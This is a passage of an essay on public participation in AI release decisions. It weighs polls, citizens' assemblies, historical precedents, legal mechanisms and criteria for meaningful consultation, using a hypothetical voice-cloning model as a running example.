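Users can still change a developer's decision. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users who had grown attached to the older model protested. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. No survey of the public had affected the availability of a particular model so quickly or so visibly. The subscribers succeeded because they could complain loudly and cancel their payments, unlike people who had never used GPT-4o or who thought OpenAI should have removed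 it sooner.

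## Whether members of the public can judge a release decision

No developer is known to have asked the public about releasing a particular model, so nobody can say from experience how well people would answer. But pollsters have asked thousands of Americans how fast AI should develop and who should check it, and a few organisers have brought smaller groups together to study AI for days. Polls mostly record raw opinion, which people may form on the spot. Considered judgement is what people think after hearing and questioning evidence and listening to people who disagree with them.

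### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The poll that most directly addresses release decisions is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults. It found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. In January 2025, 73% already backed safety rules that included approval from a government board before deployment, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

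Most people polled also say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. An Arabic-language news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the rest as 14% for the current pace and 5% for a faster one. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a similar result from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

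Polls that seem to cover the same subject can give very different numbers. A Wall Street Journal poll, cited by Austin, found that majorities supported immediate federal regulation (57%) and a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found hardly any support for stopping AI altogether. Quinnipiac's figure for the danger of extinction is more than twice the one in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

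| Poll, autumn 2026 | What respondents could agree with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Wall Street Journal | Pause AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards can be put in place | 63% |
| CBS News | Stop AI completely | Very few |
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
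| ABC News | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Most of these gaps have ordinary explanations. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative to stopping, and many respondents chose it. If the Journal's question combined AI development with data centres, as Austin's summary does, some respondents may have been objecting to a data centre near their home. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) puts opposition to new local data centres at 61%. People can also be somewhat concerned about extinction without thinking the risk is high.

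Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and with more checks, however pollsters put the question, and the share who told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI was 68% in both spring and summer. They are less clear about who should be in charge. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and Balara (2025) reported that voters in a Fox News poll were divided over who should regulate it. These polls don't justify a developer deciding alone, but they aren't much of an endorsement of government either.

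### Why a poll answer is not a verdict on a model

None of these questions was about a model that a company was about to release. A man who wants AI to slow down might still be happy for Larkfield to release its voice-copying model if his brother is losing his voice to throat cancer. A woman who thinks AI is developing at the right pace might want it withheld because a caller using a copied voice once robbed her mother. The 89% who want independent review before deployment have not said what the reviewers should conclude.

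A pollster could ask about Larkfield's model directly, but people often answer questions about things they know nothing about. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion on it (*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, 1980). An unreleased model is almost as unfamiliar. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 34% of Americans said they knew "just some" about AI in general, and 19% said "hardly anything".

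A short explanation before the question would help, but the result would then depend on what the pollster included, and people couldn't ask about what the pollster left out.

### What citizens concluded after days of evidence

Organisers of a mini-public try to deal with this by choosing a small group by lottery, so that it roughly reflects the population, and giving its members time to learn before they judge. Mini-publics can produce quite different answers from polls. The political scientist James Fishkin brought about 300 Britons to Manchester in 1994 for a weekend on crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%, and participants answered more factual questions correctly than before.

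The Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence was the first national mini-public on AI in the United States. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, ran it with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023, according to the Benton Institute's *Assembling public perspectives on AI* (2023). Forty randomly selected residents from 21 states met by video over eight days, according to Zhang's *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024). They heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists, and considered AI that used search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. The organisers paid them.

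The participants weighed benefits against risks. They valued AI's help with medical diagnosis but worried about errors and discrimination. They thought face recognition could improve public safety but also threaten privacy. They agreed that an AI system does serious harm if it violates people's human or civil rights, even when its output is "technically correct". Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who should be held responsible for harm.

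The evidence that they learned much is weaker. Nearly all said at the end that they knew enough to tell somebody what AI is and what it does, but people who have just spent eight days on a subject are likely to feel informed. A test before and after, like Fishkin's, would be better evidence. Zhang also helped to run the assembly and recommends holding more of them, which is another reason for caution.

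A few weeks later, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a smaller exercise in Britain. It recruited eleven members of the public to the People's Panel on AI, which followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The panel's requests included an international body to govern AI and a British system that gives citizens a central role in its decisions. Eleven people are too few to represent a country, but they were able to follow several days of specialist discussion and make proposals.

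Two earlier citizens' juries give better evidence that people can handle a hard trade-off. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues describe them in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021). In each, 18 people spent five days deciding whether they preferred a more accurate AI system that couldn't explain its decisions or a less accurate one that could. Most chose accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much. A general poll about whether AI should explain itself would probably not have shown this difference.

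None of these groups considered a release decision, though the juries came fairly close. Their members compared two systems with known strengths and weaknesses and had to say which failing was worse in a particular use. Larkfield's task is much like theirs, with a speech aid in place of the stroke unit and frauds in place of the unexplained errors.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain has already put one new and frightening technology, mitochondrial donation, to scientists, the public and Parliament in turn. Some women have faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and can pass on fatal diseases to their children. Mitochondrial donation replaces the faulty mitochondria with a donor's, so the child inherits a very small amount of DNA from a third person. Using it in treatment was illegal in Britain until Parliament approved regulations allowing it.

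The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, had a panel of scientists review the safety and effectiveness of mitochondrial donation several times between 2011 and 2014. It consulted the public separately in 2012. People in Newcastle, Cardiff and London met twice to learn about the technique and discuss it, and the regulator also ran a representative survey, open meetings and a questionnaire that anybody could fill in. In March 2013 it told the government that there was general support for allowing the treatment under strict safeguards. The House of Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords agreed later that month. The regulator still approves each patient's case separately.

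How the public was asked affected the answer here too. When the government invited comments on its draft regulations in 2014, more of the roughly 1,850 responses opposed them than supported them. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those with strong religious or ethical objections have more reason to do so than those mildly in favour. Critics could say that the government listened to the public it preferred. The government could fairly reply that the invited workshops and survey were better guides to the whole population, and that MPs, who could see both sets of results, had to vote in public.

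A developer could copy this division of work. Scientists reported on how the technique worked and how safe it seemed. Members of the public discussed whether it was acceptable, without being expected to check the biology, and elected politicians made the decision.

Other features would be much harder to copy. The law banned the treatment until Parliament acted, so scientists had to wait, whereas a developer can normally launch unless somebody stops it. The main risks fell on children whose parents had chosen the treatment, whereas releasing a model might expose strangers to fraudulent phone calls. Parliament also had time to decide. The Commons voted about 29 months after the public consultation opened, and the first clinic did not get a licence until 2017.

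### The balloon that never flew

Harvard's SCoPEx project posed a much smaller immediate risk and ended very differently. It was designed to study solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The researchers planned eventually to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in June 2021, would have tested only the equipment and released no dust.

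Harvard had set up an independent advisory committee to oversee the project. In February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. In March, the committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had engaged the public in Sweden, and the researchers agreed. The state-owned company due to launch the balloon withdrew at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much the committee's advice mattered by itself. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without a flight.

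The committee seems to have accepted that people were objecting to where the research might lead, even if the equipment test itself was harmless, and that experts on balloons and aerosols had no special standing to answer that objection. A panel evaluating a model for a developer could likewise report that the model passed its tests and add that the company should ask somebody else whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

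SCoPEx is also an example of how asking for public engagement first can end a project, even if no representative group ever discusses it. The Saami Council had good reason to want a hearing, but it couldn't speak for people in hotter countries who might one day want the technology. Similarly, if Larkfield's advisers told it to consult the public and it quietly dropped the speech aid because consultation was too much trouble, nobody would have asked patients. A developer that plans to consult the public first needs a deadline for the consultation and somebody to pay for it.

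The university researchers could also delay more easily than AI companies can, because they had no customers and no rival was about to fly the same balloon a month later.

### Technical difficulty and secret evidence

People don't need to know how a neural network works to decide whether helping 10,000 people to speak justifies 500 extra frauds a year, just as the citizens' jurors didn't need to be able to read a brain scan. The most common doubt about asking the public is that AI is too complicated, which is true of some questions. For example, nobody should ask forty randomly chosen people whether an evaluator has measured a safeguard's failure rate correctly.

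The worry about who briefs participants is harder to answer. People who start with little knowledge depend heavily on their briefing, and Larkfield can steer the result without lying if it writes the briefing and picks the witnesses. Letting critics choose half of the witnesses would help. Zhang wants public research funders to pay for assemblies so that the assemblies don't depend on companies.

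Some evidence is too dangerous to share with a panel, such as a full account of how a model breaks into banking software. Panel members would rarely need that much detail if they knew what kind of attack is possible, how likely it is and who would suffer. British courts offer a partial precedent in the special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees secret evidence and argues on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. A panel could similarly appoint its own expert to examine the full evidence and answer its questions.

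That expert would have to be able to report when the company's summary was misleading. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on its research show how much readers may otherwise have to take on trust. Even then, the panel would be relying on the expert's word, and for a few models the danger may lie in details that nobody can safely summarise. In those cases, the public might reasonably decide that a company should not impose a risk it can't explain, or that a public official with security clearance should make the decision.

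### Seven weeks at the front

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the lead among frontier models had changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would have changed about 18 times while Britain was deciding on mitochondrial donation. Even an assembly that meets for eight days needs weeks or months beforehand to recruit members and prepare evidence.

A company could recruit a panel before it had a model ready, teach its members the basics, and call them together while evaluators were running their tests. OpenAI spent about seven months preparing GPT-4 for release after training it, which would have left time for an eight-day meeting. Companies now release models far more often, so they might not have time for one.

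The seven-week figure also matters less to the public than to the developer. If Larkfield waits a month and a rival launches something similar, Larkfield loses business, but its customers lose little because they can use the rival's model. Fraudsters can use it too, so the delay won't have protected pensioners much. Speed is therefore a fairly weak reason not to ask the public, and a strong reason to put the same question to all developers at once. Only a law or an agreement between companies could make them all wait for the answer.

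### A public larger than a country

Larkfield's model would affect people in nearly every country, and forty Americans have no authority to accept risks for Brazilians. The Global Assembly of 2021 used a lottery to bring together 100 people from around the world to deliberate on climate change. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with supporters in countries including Uganda and Chile, aims to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of the international governance of AI. In September 2026 it was still running workshops to design a toolkit for the community assemblies.

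A panel of a hundred people can raise objections a company would never have thought of, but each member would stand for 80 million of the world's eight billion people. For most decisions it would be more realistic to let each country set conditions for its own market. That works tolerably for a hosted model, which a developer can switch off country by country, but badly for downloadable weights. It also leaves small countries with little influence over a company in California. These defects are serious, but they are worse when a company deliberates internally, because people in Brazil didn't choose Larkfield's executives, and the executives don't have to listen to them.

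### Lafont's objection to mini-publics

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Cristina Lafont makes a more fundamental objection. It goes roughly like this:

1. A mini-public is chosen to be like the population, so its members start with much the same opinions as everyone else.
2. Deliberation is supposed to improve those opinions, so it often changes them.
3. Once that happens, the group's conclusions no longer match what the rest of the population thinks.
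4. People outside the group have not been through the same process, and have no control over its members.
5. Asking them to accept its conclusions as their own is therefore asking them to defer blindly.

Suppose 24 of 40 panel members favour Larkfield's launch. Someone who wasn't there can't tell whether she would have joined the 24 or the 16. She can't vote the members out, and if she disagrees with them, one group of strangers has simply replaced another in making the decision. Lafont thinks this is poor self-government, however well the panel has reasoned.

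Her view has some statistical support. If 60% of the country would favour the launch after the same eight days, a random panel of 40 has about a 7% chance of a majority against it and about a 6% chance of a tie. If only 52% would favour it, the chance of a majority against rises to about one in three. A small panel is therefore a decent guide to informed opinion only when that opinion is lopsided. These figures also assume a perfectly random panel, but in practice many people decline the invitation.

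Defenders of mini-publics can point out that people often defer to others' judgment, and that someone choosing between trusting the company and trusting a panel of forty people with no commercial interest might sensibly trust the panel. This is a good argument for preferring a panel to a chief executive, but it doesn't show that either has authority over everyone else. Lafont would say that deferring to elected officials is different because citizens can remove them.

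Lafont's objection is strongest against a panel that makes the final decision. She favours mini-publics that contest decisions or start a wider debate, and Oregon's use of them fits her view fairly well. Since 2010, groups of about 20 randomly chosen citizens have occasionally spent several days studying a proposal on the state's ballot, then written a short statement that goes to all voters, who decide for themselves. A panel on Larkfield's launch could publish its reasons, including those of the 16 who disagreed, in time for legislators, journalists and customers to act on them. Proposals to give assemblies decision-making power over AI would need a more direct answer to her objection.

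### Judging the rules instead of each launch

Several of these difficulties shrink if the public judges standing rules and limits on risk, and a regulator or independent tester applies them to each model. Members of the public can then take months, consider invented cases that reveal no secrets, and reach conclusions that apply to every company. Mitochondrial donation works roughly this way, since Parliament decided once to allow the treatment and the regulator handles individual patients. The approach also fits what people already tell pollsters, because they have fairly firm views on whether somebody should be able to block a dangerous model but can't have views on a particular model they haven't heard of.

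A rule has to be specific to be of much use. If an assembly says that voice models must be "reasonably safe", whoever applies the rule will make the real decision. Suppose instead that the assembly accepts at most 100 extra frauds a year for every 10,000 people helped, counts rough copies of a voice as failures of the safeguards, and requires somebody to repay the victims. If testers expect Larkfield's model to cause 300 frauds for every 10,000 people it helps, the company can't launch it yet, and both the company and everybody else can see why.

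Rules also go out of date. Larkfield's next model might copy a person's face in live video as well as their voice, and people who accepted a limit on telephone fraud did not also accept fake video calls that appear to come from a kidnapped child. Whoever applies the limits needs to send a model back to the public, or to Parliament, when it can do something the rules do not cover. Most people might also think it a terrible idea to release a model that meets every limit. So the public would still sometimes have to judge a particular release, but perhaps once a year instead of every few weeks.

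Such limits would bind a reluctant company only if they were law. Larkfield could adopt them voluntarily, which would be better than inventing its own in private, but it could also drop them the first time they prevented a launch.

### Three ways of deciding compared

| | Internal deliberation | Expert consultation | Public participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Highest | High, if the company gives enough access | Low without a good briefing |
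| Knowledge of effects | Patchy | Good within each expert's field | Good on people's own lives, poor on overall numbers |
| Authority over acceptable risk | Only over risks to the company itself | None from expertise alone | Some, and most when an elected body decides |
| Independence | Low | Depends on who chooses, pays and publishes | High if outsiders run it |
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Days to months | Months, or weeks with a standing panel |
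| Accountability | To the board and investors, and to the public through law | To professional peers, and to readers if experts can publish | Weak for a panel, stronger for elected politicians |

Insiders' knowledge of the model is less reliable than the table suggests, as the oversights in Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview showed. Outsiders with good access can sometimes understand a model's risks better than its developers do, but they usually need the developers' data.

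Some experts would dispute the entry for the public's knowledge of effects, since people can be badly wrong about what a technology will do. People are more reliable about their own circumstances. A pensioner knows whether she would hang up on a caller who sounded like her frightened grandson, even if she doesn't know how common voice fraud is.

The row on authority over acceptable risk is the most contested. Himmelreich would probably give that authority to democratic institutions, without public participation. Lafont's objection counts against a panel with binding power, and Goodin's all-affected principle counts against any purely national body. The entry "Some" is a compromise, meaning that a developer has a stronger claim to impose a risk if a fairly chosen and well-informed group of the people who would bear it has accepted it, but that the group's acceptance doesn't bind people outside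 it.

Public participation loses most of its independence when a developer runs it, as in the exercises that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta sponsored. An unpaid evaluator such as METR is more independent than a citizens' panel that Larkfield recruits, briefs and pays.

Public panels seem less accountable than people might expect. Nobody can vote out forty citizens who gave bad advice, and the panel disbands afterwards, whereas executives stay in their jobs and can face lawsuits. But if a panel only advises, whoever makes the decision is still responsible for it. If Larkfield releases a model against a panel's published advice and fraud doubles, the company will have to explain why it rejected that advice.

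## What makes a claim of societal input substantive

Larkfield could publish a panel's advice, reject all of it and still announce that society had a part in the launch of its voice-copying model. Nine features of a consultation help readers tell whether anyone outside the company could have affected the outcome. Each requires the company to spend time or money or give up some control, which is probably why companies leave out so many of them.

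### A real question, asked in time

The options put to the public should include not releasing the model. If Larkfield asks 2,000 adults only which warning should play before a copied voice, a man who wants the launch cancelled has to choose between versions of a product he opposes, and the company can then count him among the people who helped shape it. When the option not to release is missing, the published questions cover only how to launch, not whether to. The question should also allow for answers between launching and cancelling, because some people would accept the launch on certain conditions. By asking the full question, the company accepts that it might lose a product it has spent two years building.

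The company should also ask before it decides. Once Larkfield has signed contracts with telephone companies and booked its advertising, a panel would struggle to stop the launch. A launch date set before the consultation is the clearest sign that the company asked too late. If the model would earn £500,000 a week, an eight-week consultation delays £4 million of sales, though some of those customers will still buy later. Larkfield can also ask too early, before its evaluators have results, and then people will have to rely on guesses about the model. The best time is after the main tests and before anyone at the company has promised a launch date.

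### Who takes part, and how many

A company that says it consulted 1,000 people might mean a random sample, the first thousand volunteers or its keenest customers. It should publish how it selected participants, how many it invited and how many refused. A headcount without these details is a bad sign, because proper selection costs money and often produces a smaller, less impressive number.

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a question that divides the public evenly is about 0.98/√*n*. The chance that the sample contains nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population is 0.98^*n*.

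| Size of random sample | Margin of error | Expected members of a 2% group | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 0.8 | 45% |
| 100 | 10 points | 2 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 20 | Practically zero |

If 22 members of a random panel of 40 favour the launch, support in the country could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A survey of 1,000 people would measure overall support much more precisely, but Larkfield would still learn little from it about small groups. If 2% of adults are hiding from a violent former partner, the survey would include about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that group would be about 22 points.

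These margins account only for random sampling error. If 40% of adults oppose the launch but opponents are twice as likely as everyone else to accept the invitation, about 57% of the participants will be opponents, and inviting more people won't correct this. A larger sample can even make biased results look more convincing. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes how Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users across 159 countries in a single week. A random sample that large would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But people who don't use Claude had no chance of selection, so the interviews can't show what the public thinks, though they may be useful for learning about users.

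Larkfield should therefore recruit some people deliberately. It could fill 35 of the 40 seats by lottery and reserve five for people at particular risk, whom refuges and fraud charities could help to find. Several seats are better than one, because one woman can't speak for everybody in hiding. But five of 40 seats would give a 2% group more than six times its share of the votes. If the panel votes, the organisers could count each reserved seat as 0.16 of a vote and each of the others as 1.12, or report the two groups' votes separately. Separate reports are probably better, because if all five people at risk opposed the launch, a weighted total could hide it.

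Taking part can also be hard work, especially for people who have to describe traumatic experiences. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include developers and campaign groups. Its 2022 paper *Making AI Inclusive* recommends that organisers recognise participation as labour and address the difference in power between a company and the people it consults. Paying participants recognises their labour but does not address the difference in power, since Larkfield can pay everyone well and still ignore them.

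### Who runs it, and what participants see

Somebody independent of the developer should run the consultation, including moderating the discussions and writing the report, because whoever words the questions and summarises the answers can change the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) notes that specialist organisations often run such exercises, and compares them to the vendors that supply election systems. An outside convener costs more and may publish something embarrassing to the developer. It may also not be fully independent, since an organisation that hopes for another contract has a reason to please its client. To reduce that pressure, the developer could pay the whole fee in advance and give up any right to edit the report. Better still, several developers could pay into a fund that chooses the convener for them.

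Participants should see the important evidence, including evaluations that make the model look bad. If a panel hears that Larkfield's safeguards fail 1% of the time, but not that the rate is 4% when rough copies are counted, it will overestimate the model's safety. One sign of a selective briefing is that it gives numbers for the benefits but describes the risks only in words. Full evidence takes longer to explain, and a participant might leak it to a rival or a fraudster. Confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk of leaks, as can having an expert see the secret parts on the panel's behalf.

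### What the answer can change

A company should state how input will affect its decision before asking for it. Otherwise it can wait for the result and then decide how much the result counts. Larkfield could promise to cancel the launch if most of the panel object, to delay it by 90 days, or to publish a reasoned reply at least 21 days before launch. The reply is the weakest promise, but it gives critics time to respond. A company that says only that the public's views will "inform" its decision hasn't promised any particular effect. A company that promises more gives up the freedom to disregard an answer it thinks is mistaken.

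Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for describing such promises, which they call the Democracy Levels. They drew partly on Arnstein's ladder of participation and partly on the levels engineers use to describe how far a car drives itself. Their levels measure how much power over a decision has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process. They illustrate the scale with rules on persuasion by AI, but it applies just as well to a release:

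| Level | The democratic process | What it would mean for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Has no formal role | The chief executive approves the launch |
| L1 | Informs the company | A panel gives its opinion, and the company decides what to do with it |
| L2 | Produces a specific decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The panel orders a six-month delay, which stands unless the board publishes reasons that meet agreed criteria |
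| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's "no" cancels the launch |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met | Every model that can copy a voice from under 15 seconds of speech goes to a panel |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes happen, through checks and balances | Citizens' bodies can change the 15-second trigger or send other models to a panel |

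The public input exercises that developers have published so far mostly fit L1. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums there and, with some hesitation, Anthropic's public constitution. Even moving release decisions to L2 would make a large difference, because the panel's decision would then take effect by default, whereas at L1 the launch goes ahead if the company does nothing.

The difference between L3 and L4 also matters for releases because at L3, Larkfield still chooses which models to put to a vote. It could hold a binding vote on a harmless transcription tool, win easily, and never hold one on the voice model. L4's automatic trigger removes that choice, although engineers might then avoid the trigger by designing a model that needs 16 seconds of speech.

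A process can reach a high level without being good. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, works at L4 for those decisions because its rulings are binding and regular, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can legally and technically bind itself. They warn that giving more power to a weak process may bind a company to a bad decision. A developer might therefore reasonably start at L1, but it should be able to say what would have to improve before it moved to L2.

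They don't claim that every decision needs a high level. They think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision burdens third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. One of their examples is setting the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. They also give the example of a company that keeps a veto over release decisions (L2) while letting a public process control the model's rules of behaviour (L4).

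Afterwards, the company should publish a record of what people recommended and what it did in response, including which recommendations it rejected and who rejected them. OpenAI did some of this when it listed the Model Spec proposals it had turned down. Companies without such a record tend to thank participants and then describe improvements that their engineers might have been planning anyway. To help show which changes came from the consultation, Larkfield could give the convener a sealed copy of its launch plans before the first session, to be published at the end. Keeping the record takes staff time, and it could hurt Larkfield in court if it showed that somebody had warned the company about a harm that later happened.

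### Whether a board can bind itself

A company might object that its directors can't legally let forty people from outside the company decide whether to release a model. Whether that is true depends on the country, the company's governing documents and exactly what the company promised. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts a company under its board's direction unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

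A board resolution is the weakest way to make the promise, because the same board can repeal it just before a launch. A contract is firmer. Companies often accept contractual limits, but directors who sign away too much of their judgement risk a claim that they have abandoned their duties. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly let a company agree with its shareholders to get consent from specified people or bodies before taking specified actions. A shareholder committed to the company's mission, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, could in principle use such a contract to require a citizens' panel's consent. The firmest private method is probably the charter, since Delaware allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, though the board and shareholders can later amend it.

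Larkfield also has a legal reason to promise the panel only a veto. If the board agrees not to launch without the panel's consent, the worst legal result is a lost product, which directors are usually free to forgo for good reasons. If the board agrees to launch whenever the panel approves, it might have to release a model after the company's engineers discover a new danger, and directors can't sensibly promise to ignore what they learn later. A panel should therefore be able to stop or delay a launch but not to compel one.

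Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion than most directors, because Delaware also requires them to weigh the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for balancing those interests badly. A pensioner who relied on Larkfield's promise couldn't sue merely because she was at risk. A promise to a public official solves part of this problem. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general already covers its safety committee's right of approval, and a similar agreement could cover a citizens' panel. Some legal risk would remain, because no court is known to have ruled on a citizens' veto over a product launch.

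Another approach would put citizens on the company's board. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, published a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or to add the assembly to the board. This would remove the need to bind the board to an outside verdict. If the citizens became full legal directors, however, they would owe duties to the company and might have to meet at short notice when a model went wrong. An assembly with a veto over a few kinds of decision seems more workable.

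### Letting outsiders challenge the result

Even a careful panel can miss something, so people who weren't on it should be able to challenge its conclusion or how the company used it. For Larkfield, that might mean publishing the decision, giving organisations 14 days to object, and having somebody independent rule on the objections before launch. A feedback form read by the company's own staff doesn't by itself give outsiders a way to challenge the decision. Allowing challenges delays the launch and can attract bad-faith objections, including from competitors who want to prolong the delay.

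Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that contestation of this kind is as important as participation, because nobody can permanently settle what the public interest requires and people discover new uses and harms of a general-purpose model after its release. They also note that a company that controls a consultation can leave contentious subjects off the agenda. They set out three conditions for letting the public challenge such decisions.

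People first need to be able to organise. Most complaints procedures treat each complaint separately, which suits somebody who wants one decision reversed but not a thousand people with the same problem. A group can pool money and expertise, and its members can learn from one another. Cohen and Suzor give the example of Australia's illegal "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly demanded money from people who had received benefits. Direct complaints, social media campaigns, press coverage, a class action and several official inquiries together exposed it. Cohen and Suzor suggest objective criteria for who may bring a challenge, to keep out vexatious objectors without letting the company admit only groups it likes. For example, Larkfield might accept objections from any registered charity that works with fraud victims, whether or not the company had invited the charity to comment.

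The next condition is a separation of powers, which Cohen and Suzor take from theories of government. They favour many partly independent people who check one another over a single body that can overrule everyone else. In one of their examples, a production manager at a drug company can override a quality manager's adverse findings only if the chief executive signs off. Requiring the signature forces a conversation and makes one person clearly responsible, though it doesn't prevent a bad decision. They think OpenAI's board failed in November 2023 partly because it could dismiss Sam Altman without giving specific reasons, which made the decision look arbitrary to outsiders. A citizens' panel that could veto decisions without explaining why could fail in the same way.

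People who act as checks on a company also need protection from it. Most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult it on plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Twitter dissolved its safety council after a change of owner. Cohen and Suzor suggest letting shareholders or independent committees appoint such people, protecting whistleblowers by law, and adopting rules against conflicts of interest.

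The remaining condition is access to alternative and independent information. A fraud charity can't effectively challenge Larkfield's failure rate if Larkfield is its only source of information. Cohen and Suzor want lawmakers to give third parties several ways to get information and take part in audits, which goes further than letting an evaluator publish its main conclusions.

### Agreement or opposition

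These accounts of good participation differ most over how to treat people who disagree. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has described an online deliberation held in 44 groups of ten. An AI system summarised the discussion and reminded quiet people to speak. Each group had to find ideas that all its members could accept, and only those went forward, so the most drastic proposals went no further than the group stage.

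This is a good way to find compromises, and it can stop a few loud people from dominating. But the rule removes drastic proposals, and in a release decision, refusing to launch may be one of them. Suppose 30% of people couldn't live with Larkfield's launch, and another 30% couldn't live with its cancellation. The chance that a random table of ten includes nobody from a given group is 0.7^10, or about 3%. So about 97% of tables would reject a launch, and the same share would reject a cancellation. Most would probably settle on something milder, such as a warning sound and a compensation fund. If Larkfield then launched with both, it could claim broad agreement, even though nearly every table would have rejected the launch if asked about it directly.

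Cohen and Suzor worry about this kind of result. They quote the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that reaching consensus can involve excluding someone, and they want procedures that leave room for dissent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also criticises the attention that research on AI and democracy gives to random selection and deliberation, which AI laboratories have helped to fund.

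Contestation is biased towards people who are already organised. A trade association can object to a launch within a day, while people who have lost their voices to cancer may have no group to argue for the launch. Random selection gives those patients a small chance of a seat without requiring them to campaign. Cohen and Suzor accept this much, since they want contestation to accompany deliberation rather than replace it.

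A consultation can use both if the company decides in advance what happens when participants disagree. Larkfield could use Tang's rule to work out the best terms for a launch, then ask each participant privately whether to launch on those terms, and publish the minority's reasons. Outsiders could then challenge the result. If participants can't agree and Larkfield hasn't decided in advance what to do, the company will go ahead with its own plan.

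Ovadya and colleagues differ from Cohen and Suzor mainly in emphasis. The Ovadya scale ranks a democratic process higher as it gains power, but a process can reach L3 without giving outsiders any right of appeal. Checks and balances become part of the definition only at L5. Lafont would object to a citizens' verdict at L3 that no one could challenge, and Cohen and Suzor's argument supports the same objection. An L2 process with a strong right of challenge may therefore be better than a higher-ranked L3 process with none.

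### Reopening the decision after release

Some effects appear only when millions of people use a model, so there should also be a way to reopen the release decision. A process lacks this feature when the company promises to "monitor" its model but sets no review date, names no measure of harm and gives no outsider the power to request a review. Reopening the decision can also harm customers. A man who speaks through Larkfield's model every day would suffer badly if the company withdrew it without an alternative. Reopening also achieves little once a model's weights are public, which is a reason to be stricter about the other features before releasing them.

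In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose one way to learn when a review is due. People who think an AI system has harmed them or behaved badly report what happened. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and acts if the patterns meet certain conditions. The administrator might be the developer, an outside body, or an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Dai and colleagues knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

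Their main precedent is the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines, which two federal agencies run. If reports of heart inflammation after a particular vaccine exceed the usual rate, officials investigate that vaccine. A single report proves very little, and even a cluster doesn't prove that the vaccine was the cause, but a cluster helps investigators decide where to look.

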